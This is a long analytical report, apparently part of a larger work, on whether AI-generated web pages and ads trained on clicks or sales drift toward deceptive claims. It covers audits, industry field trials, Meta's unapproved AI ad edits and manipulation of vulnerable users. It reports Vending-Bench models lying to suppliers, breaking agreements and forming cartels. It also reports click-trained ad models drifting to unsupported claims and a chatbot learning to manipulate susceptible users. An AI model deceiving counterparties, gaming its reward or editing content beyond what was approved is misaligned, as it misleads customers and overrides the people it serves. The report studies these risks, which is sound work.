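The explanations also make the prompts harder to compare. A model told to maximize sales will naturally describe its button as a way to boost sales, so the business rules could raise the count by changing only the explanation. Of the 210 additional instances under the business rules, 175 were interface interference, the category that includes color. Another 31 were social engineering, which is harder to attribute to the explanations because it often appears in the component's text.

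The coders often disagreed at first, but after they wrote a handbook with narrower definitions, their agreement reached 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like Cohen's kappa. This shows that they applied the handbook consistently, but not that its definitions are right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some components remained controversial.

Krauß's count has a similar problem. The researchers added four categories of their own, including "(fake) discount" and placing a product first on the page, and they call these additions "arguable". These four categories account for 30 of the 101 instances on the final pages, and visual prominence accounts for another 17. Without these 47, the average falls from about five per page to fewer than three. The testimonials, low-stock notices and time limits remain, so the main finding holds under a stricter count, though perhaps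 not on every page.

The audit could also miss deception because Chen and colleagues excluded JavaScript, which runs countdown timers. They tested components in isolation and found none of the endorsements that were common on Krauß's full pages.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on visual steering more than human designers do. They compare their results with the 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues, in which social engineering accounted for 91% of deceptive designs and interface interference for 5.6%. But the crawl searched for suspicious text, so it would have missed most uses of color and layout, which probably explains much of the difference.

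### Prompts meant to prevent deceptive designs

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tested three prompts meant to reduce deceptive designs. The first told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns. The second listed six things the design should not do, such as hiding important information. The third gave twelve rules based on human values, including protecting users' economic interests, ensuring informed consent and helping users "feel calm and in control".

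The researchers generated 216 new components of six types with these prompts and compared them with the matching components from the first study. They generated 72 components per prompt, half with each of two models.

| Prompt | Components with a deceptive design | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Instances of social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 | 11 |
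| Usability rules | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| Avoid deception | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| List of things to avoid | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 | 11 |

The human values prompt did best, but the differences among the five prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Comparing only the human values prompt and the prompt with no stated goal also falls slightly short of the usual threshold (p of about 0.07). The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

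No prompt reduced social engineering. The human values prompt mainly reduced interface interference, from 43 instances to 26, and forced action, such as making users register, from 15 to 6. Chen and colleagues report that the rule about feeling calm led models to choose neutral colors and less cluttered layouts. The informed consent rule led one model to label a button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now". These changes may well make a shop more pleasant, but nothing in the table suggests that such a prompt would stop a model from writing "Only 3 left" when there is plenty of stock.

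Asking a model to repair a finished page isn't reliable either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, when asked to make page elements less manipulative, removed the suspect code in 45% of cases and sometimes added new deceptive designs.

### A simulated business with a profit goal

All the models in these two studies predate 2026. Some evidence on newer ones comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on long tasks. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The simulation contains no ads, but it shows how honest models are when their only stated aim is profit.

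In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending-machine test with an average balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival models and ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Some of this behavior occurred in a version of the test where several models competed on the same street. Сизов (2026) writes in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that the models could report problems to a management address, which acknowledged their messages but never intervened. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

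Models often misremember prices, so a false figure isn't necessarily a lie. Andon Labs' follow-up, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The second supplier, which could not check this, matched the invented price.

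But the profit goal didn't make every model lie. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model, an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also reports no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, although it took part in some price cartels and earned much less than earlier versions.

Andon Labs attributes the differences among the Claude models partly to training. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.8, Anthropic removed training on business skills and on resisting hostile agents. Andon Labs believes this business training contributed to the dishonesty of earlier models. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues more broadly that models misbehave when their training environment rewards it. Comparing released models can't confirm this, because they differ in many other ways. But if Andon Labs is right, a model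 that an advertiser has only prompted may already have learned from its developer's training that dishonesty is rewarded.

The lies that Andon Labs documents in most detail are ones the models told suppliers in negotiations, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models would deceive customers in an ad.

### Where these habits come from

No customer saw the pages in the Krauß and Chen studies, and no click or sale changed the models that wrote them. The studies therefore measure a tendency the models had before any advertiser or ad platform trained them on sales. The 15.8-point increase under business rules shows only that the models associate selling with these designs, not that training on sales changed them.

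The models most likely learned these deceptive techniques from their training text and code. Krauß and colleagues point out that designers copy successful shops, and that models trained on the web may reproduce what is on it. ChatGPT's explanations also read like marketing advice, citing "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". Neither study examined the training data, so this remains an inference. If some shops adopted fake timers because tests showed higher sales, the models may have learned designs that people had already optimized this way.

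This starting point matters because, under the odds formula for training, a false claim found in half of all drafts rises to 73% when δ/β equals 1. Limited-time messages may already appear about half the time when someone asks a model to revise a page to sell more, since Krauß and colleagues counted 11 of them on 20 final pages. If shoppers responded well to false ones, even mild optimization could make them standard.

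## Field trials of ad generators trained on clicks and conversions

Several companies have trained ad-writing models on real people's clicks and tested them on live traffic. Clicks or revenue rose in every trial described here. But the best-documented trials did not compare how often live ads made false claims before and after click training, so they can't show whether the ads became more deceptive. The clearest sign of such a change comes from an offline test at Microsoft in 2021.

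### Meta's AdLlama

AdLlama powers Meta's tool for generating ad text, and advertisers can use, edit or ignore the variations it suggests. They can run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

Jiang and colleagues started from a small Llama 2 model that Meta had already trained to imitate good rewrites of ads. They trained the reward model on about 7 million of the text-only pairs described earlier, which came from advertisers' past tests of human-written ads. Facebook had shown each text at least 2,000 times. On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

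The last step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The ad-writing model generates ads, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the ad-writing model in small steps to make high-scoring ads more likely. The KL and length penalties described earlier limited how much the model changed. Even so, after a certain number of steps, the text became irrelevant or repetitive while its scores kept rising. The researchers chose which version to release using a second reward model and a small round of human ratings. Those checks can catch badly written ads but might miss false claims in fluent ones.

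From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though not more ads. The additional variations may have produced some of the extra clicks by giving the delivery system more versions to choose from.

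The trial limited optimization by giving AdLlama only one round of training on old ads and requiring advertisers to select each text before it ran. An honest seller would probably reject "free shipping" if the shop charges for delivery, but a hurried one might miss the error and a dishonest one might choose the text because of it. The rise in ad variations suggests that AdLlama's text was not obviously worse, although advertisers may also like text that flatters their products.

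The paper and its appendices report no measure of accuracy, complaints, refunds, policy violations or conversions. The closest they come is a remark, without figures, that the machine-written examples used to train the imitation model had "higher hallucination rates" than human-written ones. Meta could have checked for drift, because it had two randomly assigned groups and the text from each.

### What a rise in clicks can mean

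Suppose the Nightjar's maker starts with the vague line "Sleep, reimagined." The maker could make the ad clearer ("Bedside sound machine, $60"), aim it at people with a particular problem ("Noisy neighbors?"), or exaggerate by calling the machine "clinically proven." Any of these changes could raise the click rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, a difference of only two clicks per thousand showings.

The average click rate is also a poor way to detect drift. Suppose the share of ads with a false claim rose from 2% to 13%, as in an earlier illustration, and each of those ads got 20% more clicks than an honest one. The overall click rate would rise by only about 2%. A 6.7% gain could therefore occur without any drift, or with a large increase in false claims.

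Purchase data would help only a little, since buyers have read the product page but haven't yet tried the product.

### Microsoft's offline test

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, describe a system that writes search ads for Microsoft's Bing from an advertiser's landing page. They first trained a model on about 6 million human-written ads, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores its ads received from a click predictor.

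The researchers expected the predictor to give high scores to attractive phrases such as "free shipping" whether or not the seller offered it, so they penalized generated ads for using certain words and phrases that were not on the landing page, including "lowest price", "best" and any number. Milder words such as "official" avoided the penalty if they appeared either on the landing page or in the advertiser's own ad. To measure the penalty's effect, the researchers also trained a version without it.

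| Version | Predicted click score | Ads breaking the phrase rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before click training | 0.290 | 7.4% |
| Click training, no penalty | 0.357 | 84.0% |
| Click training with penalty | 0.312 | 0.5% |

Without the penalty, almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free". In a variant that also used the person's search query, the share of rule-breaking ads rose from 14.0% to 89.2%. This is close to the before-and-after comparison needed to establish drift, since the starting model and landing pages were the same and nobody had asked for unsupported claims.

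The 84% figure is higher than the share of ads that were false. A shop's site can be official without using the word "official", and the researchers built the list from the phrases that raised predicted clicks the most, where drift was most likely. The training also relied on predicted clicks, and the live test used only the version with the penalty.

The predictor had learned from human-written ads, many of them presumably honest. Training on clicks can produce false claims even if the ads it learns from are true. If ads that truthfully offer free shipping get more clicks, a model can learn to advertise free shipping for every shop, including those that don't offer it.

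Click training with the penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy. Human judges rated 1,000 ads from each model and found 93.4% accurate before click training and 94.8% after, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not rate ads from the version trained without the penalty.

A list of phrases can still miss a misleading ad. In one of the paper's examples, the search is "bank america vet practice loans" and the advertiser is a lender called 1st Med. The model without click training generated "See Why Vets Love 1st Med". The click-trained model, with the penalty, generated "Bank of America Veterinary Loans - See Why Vets Love Us." Wang and colleagues use the example to show how well the ads match searches, but a reader could easily mistake the advertiser for Bank of America. The system Microsoft put online did not use search queries, so this mistake is less likely there.

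The live test lasted 8.8 days and measured only clicks, which rose by 1.3%, and revenue, which rose by 1.7%. Microsoft then adopted the system for most of this traffic.

### Alibaba's product titles

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) came closer to a full feedback loop in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* by training on shoppers' responses to machine-written text. Their method, CTOP, writes product titles for ads on an Alibaba shopping platform.

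Researchers had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, each imitating a different successful ad. For two weeks, shoppers in 5% of the platform's traffic saw either one of these titles or the human-written original. Each machine-written title that drew more clicks than the original was paired with it as the preferred text for training. Pairs with larger gains in clicks got more weight, and the weight doubled if a second, identical test group gave the same ranking. The researchers trained a model on 500,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

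On a million new products, the trained model's titles got 4.76% more clicks than the human-written ones, while titles from a model with only a simple prompt got 9.83% fewer. The method has been in full use since late 2024 and has raised clicks by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%.

The only control on content that the paper describes is a line in the prompt telling the model not to invent details such as prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements. The paper reports no test of whether the model followed this instruction, and no figures on accuracy, refunds or complaints. The training rewarded a winning title whether or not it followed the instruction, and the extra weight for large gains would favor any false claim that won by a wide margin.

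Much of the improvement may be harmless, since the human-written titles were often stuffed with keywords and hard to read. Other changes are harder to judge, such as those to the title for a heated knee massager. The original title called it "Warming & Therapeutic". The trained model's title began "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a customer's testimonial, and added "Bonus Herbal Pads Included". The pads may well appear in the product data, which the paper does not include. Alibaba had that data and could generate titles with the model from before and after click training, so it could have checked such claims.

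### Systems deployed in 2026

Baidu's INTERACTOR provides the most information about accuracy. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *INTERACTOR* that the system writes the longer descriptions under search ads, has another model compare each draft with the landing page, and revises the draft. It has served most of Baidu's search ad traffic since late May 2026. Baidu updates the click predictor daily with new clicks, so people's responses to INTERACTOR's own ads can affect the reward in later training.

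The reward also includes consistency with the landing page and useful knowledge. Under the published weights, failing the landing-page check lowers the reward as much as a drop of 40 percentage points in predicted click rate, more than three times the average predicted rate. About one description in eight still failed the check.

| Method | Consistent with landing page | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|
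| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted with examples | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| CTOP's method | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| Baidu's previous system | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| INTERACTOR, next-to-last step | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| INTERACTOR, final text | 87.2% | 12.4% |

The methods with the highest predicted click rates were not the least accurate, so a platform can apparently improve click rates and accuracy together. But the table can't isolate the effect of click training, because INTERACTOR and Baidu's previous system were also trained with rewards for accuracy, and the prompted Gemini is a different model from the others. The accuracy check fails any description with an unsupported feature, even a plausible one. It also uses the same instructions as the check in INTERACTOR's training, which may inflate INTERACTOR's score.

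In the paper's main example, a draft ad for electric pianos offered free shipping and a limited-time discount, neither of which was in the landing-page text. The checker caught the free-shipping claim, but the final version still advertised "limited-time discounts", which may be a case of the false urgency common in online shops.

In the live test, INTERACTOR raised ad revenue by 0.74%. Human reviewers gave their top grade to a larger share of its descriptions than of the previous system's, a difference of 7 percentage points in samples of 400 from each. The grade covers overall quality, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions made false claims. People can report bad ads with a button, but Baidu published no comparison of reports for the two systems. Such a comparison could not have measured the effect of training on predicted clicks, because Baidu had trained both systems that way.

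JD.com uses a similar loop for pictures. *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model suggests edits to existing ad images and JD.com shows the edited versions to shoppers. The clicks produced 68,704 preference pairs for further training. In a one-week test with about 20 million showings, edited images got 6.86% more clicks than the originals. Professionals first reviewed every image for visual quality and a good fit between product and background. One of the 28 features that guide the edits is the number of products shown, so an edit could attract clicks by showing three bottles when the price covers one, and a review of appearance alone might not catch that.

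*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains at Meta without retraining the writing model. A ranking model trained on past experiments guided the drafting, people reviewed the messages, and a live test identified the best one. In an email campaign with 5.1 million recipients, the best of 40 AI messages had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best of 10 human ones. Part of that gap comes from having four times as many AI messages to choose from.

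Only 22 of the 50 messages beat the average human-written one, so the gain came from a few outliers. Such outliers can determine the direction of drift. The published prompts include the instruction to "push the creative further" and don't mention accuracy. Lee and colleagues report only engagement, and people decide whether to open an email before reading it.

Other systems are designed for broader goals. Xiaohongshu's headline generator, described in *Beyond Quality* (2025), is designed to produce varied as well as high-quality headlines, and it raised clicks by 1.4%. Baidu's *RELATE* (2026) includes conversion rate in its reward.

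In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested generated headlines in a Baidu content feed, with a penalty for unfaithful ones. Clicks rose by 2.57% and dwell time, the time people spend reading, rose by 0.87%. If dwell time here means total reading time, the time per click fell by about 1.7%. Some readers may have found less than the headline promised, or the new headlines may have attracted more casual readers.

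### A comparison that would detect drift

A platform could test, without a live trial, whether click training makes an ad-writing model produce more false claims. It would give the same product pages to the versions of the model from before and after the training, mix their ads together, and have reviewers check every claim against the product data without knowing which version wrote it. If the share of ads with false claims rose from 2% to 3%, about 3,800 ads from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta's trial, by comparison, covered about 640,000 ad variations. As in El and Zou's experiment, separating the effect of the clicks from that of extra training would require a third model, trained on randomly chosen winners.

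In a live trial, the false claims people see would also depend on which drafts advertisers select and how often the delivery system shows each ad. Reviewers would need to sample the model's drafts, the texts that advertisers selected, and the ads that people saw, weighted by how often they appeared. If false claims were equally common in the trained and comparison groups' drafts and selected texts, but more common in the ads shown to the trained group's audience, the delivery system would be the cause.

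Refunds and complaints can reveal problems that checking an ad's claims would miss, such as a monthly fee that the ad never mentions. The platform should count them per purchase, because more sales bring more refunds even when every ad is honest. Exaggeration should raise the refund rate, while clearer writing and better matching of ads to shoppers should lower it or leave it unchanged. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 15,000 purchases in each group, and the trial would have to run past the deadline for returns. Alibaba and JD.com are well placed to track refunds and complaints because they handle orders themselves, whereas Meta would usually need the data from advertisers.

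A steady refund rate would not prove that the ads were accurate, though, because buyers who never learn that the Nightjar had no clinical trial won't return it for that reason.

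## Inaccurate and unapproved claims from production ad tools

The companies that ran these field trials published average results and only a few of the ads. Advertisers and their agencies have described individual ads that platform tools got wrong, mostly on Facebook and Instagram. Their accounts show that a live ad can misstate an offer or misrepresent a product without the advertiser's knowledge. But advertisers can rarely see why a platform showed one version more than another, so these accounts are poor evidence on whether platforms showed false versions more often because they led to more sales.

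### Discounts the shop had turned off

Around the start of November 2026, the digital marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen warned on LinkedIn that Meta could add a shop's discounts to an ad even if the shop had turned promotions off. The trade site PPC Land covered the problem, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, traced the story to his post.

The problem arises when an advertiser copies an ad whose promotions switch is off. The copy can still show offers that Meta detects on the shop's website if a separate setting is on in Commerce Manager, the tool shops use to manage the products they list with Meta. Advertisers can prevent this by changing that setting. Hutchinson quotes no response from Meta.

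Meta's tool took these discounts from the shop's own website, so whether such an ad deceives anyone depends on the terms of the offer. If the Nightjar's website gives everyone 20% off, an ad repeating the offer is true, and the maker loses $12 on each buyer who would have paid the full $60. If the offer is only for first-time customers and the ad doesn't say so, it misleads everyone else. Hutchinson mentions no customer who clicked on such an ad and then couldn't get the discount.

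Meta's system can also show detected offers to the people it predicts are most likely to respond, according to Social Media Today. The prediction therefore affects who sees a discount, but the discount itself comes from the shop.

Google introduced a similar feature, automated promotions, on October 12, according to *Google Ads Automated Promotions Start October 12* (Digital Matters, 2026). It takes offers such as "Buy one get one free" from an advertiser's landing pages and attaches them to ads (Fernandez, 2026, *Google Ads now reads offers off your landing pages*). Advertisers can opt out, and the feature applies only to accounts with no promotions of their own, but some of those advertisers may have decided against adding any.

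Google says it rechecks each detected promotion within 24 hours, so a true claim could become false if an offer ends at midnight and stays in the ad for most of the next day. Fernandez describes how the feature works but does not report a case in which it failed.

### Edits that nobody requested

For *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, Gray (2026) interviewed agency executives in August about changes to their clients' ads. Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing said Meta turned on several AI enhancements by default and applied some to ads the agency had launched before those enhancements existed. Approving an ad once therefore did not prevent later changes.

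Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, said the more common errors included new crops that hid a disclaimer and rewritten lines that changed the meaning of an offer. These two errors matter most for deception because a buyer may rely on the offer and never see the condition attached to it. Gold said they didn't occur in every campaign, but were frequent enough that Bench now routinely checks for them. He didn't give an error rate or identify any specific ads.

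Exverus, the agency that complained of unrequested edits, gave Adweek more detail in October. Rijo recounts that Meta's AI had added sitelinks (extra links below an ad), translated the text, and made new images and carousels from brands' own photos. Exverus took down live ads to remove the changes. A translation can easily alter a claim, and a link can take a shopper to a page with different terms, but Rijo gives no example of a false translation.

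Altered pictures have attracted more attention. *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) and Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026) both covered the British tights brand Snag. Marketing Brew also spoke to an agency that advertises patios. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* summarized a Business Insider investigation that included the outdoor retailer REI and the marketer Abigail Hogue. Rijo described the case of the online bookseller Bookshop.org.

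| Advertiser | What Meta's tool did | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snag | Made models thinner, replaced Black models with white women, gave one woman three legs | Customers | Meta turned off AI testing for Snag, which is considering moving some of its ad spending elsewhere |
| REI | Showed a bicycle with two handlebars | The public | REI said that Meta had enrolled it automatically and that the image was inaccurate |
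| Abigail Hogue | Garbled the text and warped the products | Friends | Hogue asked for a refund and was still waiting weeks later |
| Patio company | Stretched a photo until grass seemed to grow over the patio | Its agency | The agency turned the feature off |
| Bookshop.org | Added an illustration | The bookseller | Bookshop.org turned off all of Meta's AI ad features |

Not all of these ads were deceptive. Few shoppers would believe that REI's bicycle had two handlebars, and the extra illustration probably misled nobody about what Bookshop.org sells. Snag's case is more serious because a shopper may judge how tights will fit from the model. Brie Read, who runs Snag, said that if an AI tool draws a rainbow handbag that doesn't exist and a customer orders it, the shop is "effectively scamming the customer".

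Some of the errors Business Insider reported never reached the public. Consultant Jessica Gleim said Meta had suggested turning a client's pajama dress into a shirt and trousers. That picture would have advertised a product the client didn't sell, but Gleim could reject it because it was only a suggestion. Such errors cause much less harm when a person has to approve the result.

TikTok has faced a similar complaint. Parisi cites a report by the gaming site IGN in which the video game publisher Finji said TikTok had made AI-generated ads without its approval. Finji objected that the ads portrayed a Black character from a game it had not yet released in a sexualized and racist way. The ads may also have given players a wrong impression of the game.

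### When switching the tools off doesn't work

Meta told Marketing Brew that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time in their account settings. Several advertisers said they had tried to opt out. Snag said it had opted out of every AI feature it could find, one at a time, before its customers noticed the altered models. The agency Formada Social said that AI features came back on when it duplicated approved ads, much like the discounts that Van der Hallen found in copied ads. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* describes a bug that turned on features that were off by default. One executive said the bug had affected most of their 15 clients.

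Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an agency that represents many beauty brands, told Parisi that she hadn't seen other cases of AI-generated ads running without the advertiser's consent, though she agreed that many features are on by default and tedious to turn off. Iced is an official partner of Meta and TikTok, so it may get better support than a small advertiser and may also have a reason to speak well of the two platforms.

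The accounts of Meta's response to Snag don't quite match. Parisi reported in February that Meta had told Snag the feature was off for all advertisers. In April, Marketing Brew reported only that Meta had turned off AI testing for Snag's account, and quoted a Meta spokesperson describing the tests as still running. The reports may concern different features, or Meta may have restarted the tests.

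### Looking for the cause

Most of the picture errors seem to have required two failures. First, an image model added something, such as a third leg, that was not in any photograph the advertiser supplied. Then a default setting, a test or a bug let the picture run without the advertiser's approval. The discounts required only the second failure. Out-of-date product data could also cause errors, especially with tools that copy offers from websites, but none of these advertisers blamed it.

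Snag's case comes closest to optimization for sales. Meta's spokesperson said the company runs its AI creative tests on "a small share of ad impressions" to help improve performance, and Read put the share of altered ads at 5%. But a test has to show a new version to some people before anyone knows how well it performs, so the altered models could have appeared even if they later performed worse than the originals. Meta would have been selecting for thinner models if it had found that they got more clicks and then shown the altered ads more often. Neither Parisi nor Marketing Brew reports how the altered ads performed.

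Harangi described a test in which the AI version did sell better. For an online shop, Edge Marketing compared an ad with a version that had the same product image and text but an AI-generated background. Over a month, the AI version led to five purchases and the original to none, but the AI version received twice the spending. If the two versions had been equally effective per dollar, there would be about a 13% chance (two-thirds to the fifth power) that all five purchases came from the AI version. Harangi did not draw a broad conclusion, and nothing she said suggests that the new background misled anyone.

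Gold warned that an ad variation "may produce a stronger click-through rate" and still mislead the customer. That combination would produce drift, but he was describing a possibility rather than a measured case.

A platform can also optimize its default settings. Meta announced that from October 28, people who tap on certain ads already running might see product pages inside its app. *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta justified the change with its own test of 117,700 advertisers, in which conversions rose by 3%. Nothing suggests that these product pages are deceptive, but a company that keeps whichever default raises conversions could adopt a misleading one in the same way. That default would affect thousands of advertisers at once, without any change to the model that writes the ads.

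Advertisers can't easily tell these causes apart. Liz DeAngelis of the agency Brainlabs argues in a column that when Meta keeps altering an ad without reporting exactly what changed, a brand may see better results and not know why. Rijo (2026), in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*, notes that the column contains no campaign data, but the argument is sound and applies equally to errors. Suppose sales of the Nightjar rise by 10% in a week when Meta's tool has changed the ad's picture, shortened its text and removed the mention of the monthly fee. The maker can't tell whether omitting the fee caused the rise, and may not even know it was omitted.

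Meta could use its own records to find out whether false claims spread through a default setting or through selection for performance. It would need to know when each false version first appeared, how well it performed and whether its share of showings grew afterwards, along with the same figures for the accurate versions. A default setting would put a false claim into many ads at once, whatever its performance, while selection would start with a few showings and increase them as results came in.

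### Meta's planned terms

Adweek said Meta's revised Commercial Terms, which were due to take effect on October 30, would make advertisers "solely responsible" for AI edits. In *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, Rijo (2026) compares these terms with earlier wording that Adweek also quoted. The earlier wording made advertisers responsible for the output of Meta's AI tools when they chose to use them. The new terms would drop that condition. A Meta spokesperson told Adweek that the company was moving its existing generative AI terms into its main ad terms.

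A week before the revised terms were due to take effect on October 30, Meta postponed them and its Self-Serve Ad Terms to November 20, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* that Meta then postponed them indefinitely. The older ad terms were still in force on November 10, according to Southern (2026) in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

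The postponement was mainly a response to publishers, who objected to a clause allowing Meta to crawl websites associated with a business's products and use the content to train and improve Meta's own products. Responsibility for errors had little to do with it. Publishers feared that the clause covered their articles, while Meta said it wanted product details from shopping sites. *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the clause in full, along with another change more relevant to edited ads. Businesses would have had to confirm that they held the rights for Meta to "create derivative works" from their content, whereas the March 2024 version mentioned only displaying, distributing and delivering it.

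Even with the pause, advertisers bear most of the risk. Meta already tells users of its programming interface that they are responsible for previewing AI-generated material before publishing it. A spokesperson told Business Insider much the same about the mangled ads. The existing commercial terms also cap Meta's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months, and require advertisers to cover third-party claims against Meta.

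### Who has reason to check

There is a reasonable case for making advertisers responsible for their ads. The Nightjar's maker knows whether the machine has been through a clinical trial, and Meta doesn't. Responsibility also gives advertisers a reason to read their ads.

But that reason disappears if the firm doesn't know an ad has changed. Bookshop.org could not have reviewed an illustration before it ran, because it didn't know an account update had turned the feature on. Meta's systems made the change and could have alerted the bookseller. Yet Meta has less to lose from an error. Suppose the Nightjar's maker spent $4,000 on Meta ads last year, and an edit advertises a discount that costs $10,000 to honor. Even if Meta were at fault, the cap would limit its payment to $4,000.

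Checking also takes time that the tools are supposed to save. If someone needs two minutes to compare each version with the approved ad, 500 versions take almost 17 hours. Bench Media's procedure for a bad edit is to pause the ad, turn off the enhancement, restore the approved material, republish the ad and check the live version again. A large brand can pay an agency to do this, but a small shop that chose an automatic tool because it had no marketing staff probably can't, and a seller who intends to deceive has no reason to do it.

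The terms only divide costs between Meta and its advertisers. They don't change whether an ad is likely to mislead customers, which is what matters under the FTC's test.

### Which errors get reported

Advertisers have a strong reason to complain about errors that cost them money or embarrass them, but much less reason to report errors that increase sales, which they may never look for.

Suppose an ad tool produces 1,000 false claims, of which 500 lose sales and 500 gain them. If advertisers report 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, the public hears of 50 errors that lost sales and five that gained them. If optimization then triples the profitable errors to 1,500, total reports rise only from 55 to 65. The errors that optimization favors could therefore become far more common with little change in the number of reports.

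Some errors are also easier to notice than others. Anyone can spot a woman with three legs and share a screenshot, but a false offer of free delivery looks ordinary until the shopper reaches the checkout, and an unsupported "clinically proven" may never look wrong. Because shoppers can miss these claims, the shortage of complaints is weak evidence that they are rare. Microsoft's click-trained model produced unsupported phrases of this kind in large numbers when nothing penalized them.

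The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Brands told Business Insider that Google's Performance Max had largely avoided Meta's worst failures, although it also crops and rewrites ads automatically. Google's tools may make fewer mistakes, but much of their output is text in search results, where a mistake attracts less attention than a distorted photograph on Instagram.

Press coverage can also exaggerate the problem. The Next Web and EMARKETER both relied on Business Insider's interviews with eight advertisers and agency executives, so their articles don't add independent cases. Agencies earn money by making and managing ads, so they have an interest in doubting tools that automate that work. Meta says that millions of advertisers find value in its tools, and satisfied customers rarely make the news. None of these reports includes the number of ads the tools changed without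 error, so readers can't calculate an error rate from them.

Outsiders would struggle to calculate an error rate themselves because they usually can't tell which ads a model made. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reported that Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI-generated media, examined Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands. The software flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, and only two of those disclosed the use of AI. It may have flagged some files wrongly, and a flag doesn't show whether Meta's tool or the brand's own designer made the picture. To calculate an error rate, Meta would have to draw a random sample of the ads its tools had changed, including the ones that sold well, and have reviewers compare each with the version the advertiser approved.

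## Evidence on exploitation of vulnerable users

An error rate is an average, so even an accurate one can look low while a small group of people receives most of the harmful ads. A person is vulnerable to an ad if it is more likely to mislead or harm them than most other people. The cause can be lasting, such as low literacy or a gambling addiction, or temporary, such as grief or debt. Vulnerability also depends on the message. A recently widowed accountant may still read a loan contract carefully but buy the Nightjar at three in the morning because an ad warned of another sleepless night. Even an accurate offer of free casino bets can seriously harm a recovering gambler.

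Experiments with simulated users show that a model can learn to exploit a small susceptible group while treating everyone else well. Studies of real people show that manipulative pages work and that some Facebook users see far more deceptive ads than others. But none of these studies trained an ad-writing model on the clicks of real vulnerable people.

### How an optimizer finds vulnerable people

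An ad system can single out vulnerable people without a label for vulnerability if they respond to ads differently from other people and the system has information that predicts the difference. In the earlier example of bereaved people buying the Nightjar at three in the morning, a system that predicts purchases could identify them from the time of day and their recent searches for funeral homes, even if nobody who built it thought about grief.

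The odds formula for training applies separately to each kind of user the model can recognize. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are grieving, and before training 2% of its messages to grieving users and to other users are exploitative. If grieving users respond well to such messages (δ/β of 3), the exploitative share of the messages they receive rises to 29%. If other users respond badly (δ/β of −1), their share falls to 0.7%. The average across all users falls from 2% to about 1.3%, so an auditor who checked only the average would conclude that training had made the chatbot safer.

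A chatbot can adapt in this way because it reads what each user writes. A tool like AdLlama works from the advertiser's material and has no information about who will see the ad. But the delivery system can have the same effect by choosing which of the tool's variations each person sees.

### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that already had safety training, in four simulated settings.

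| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
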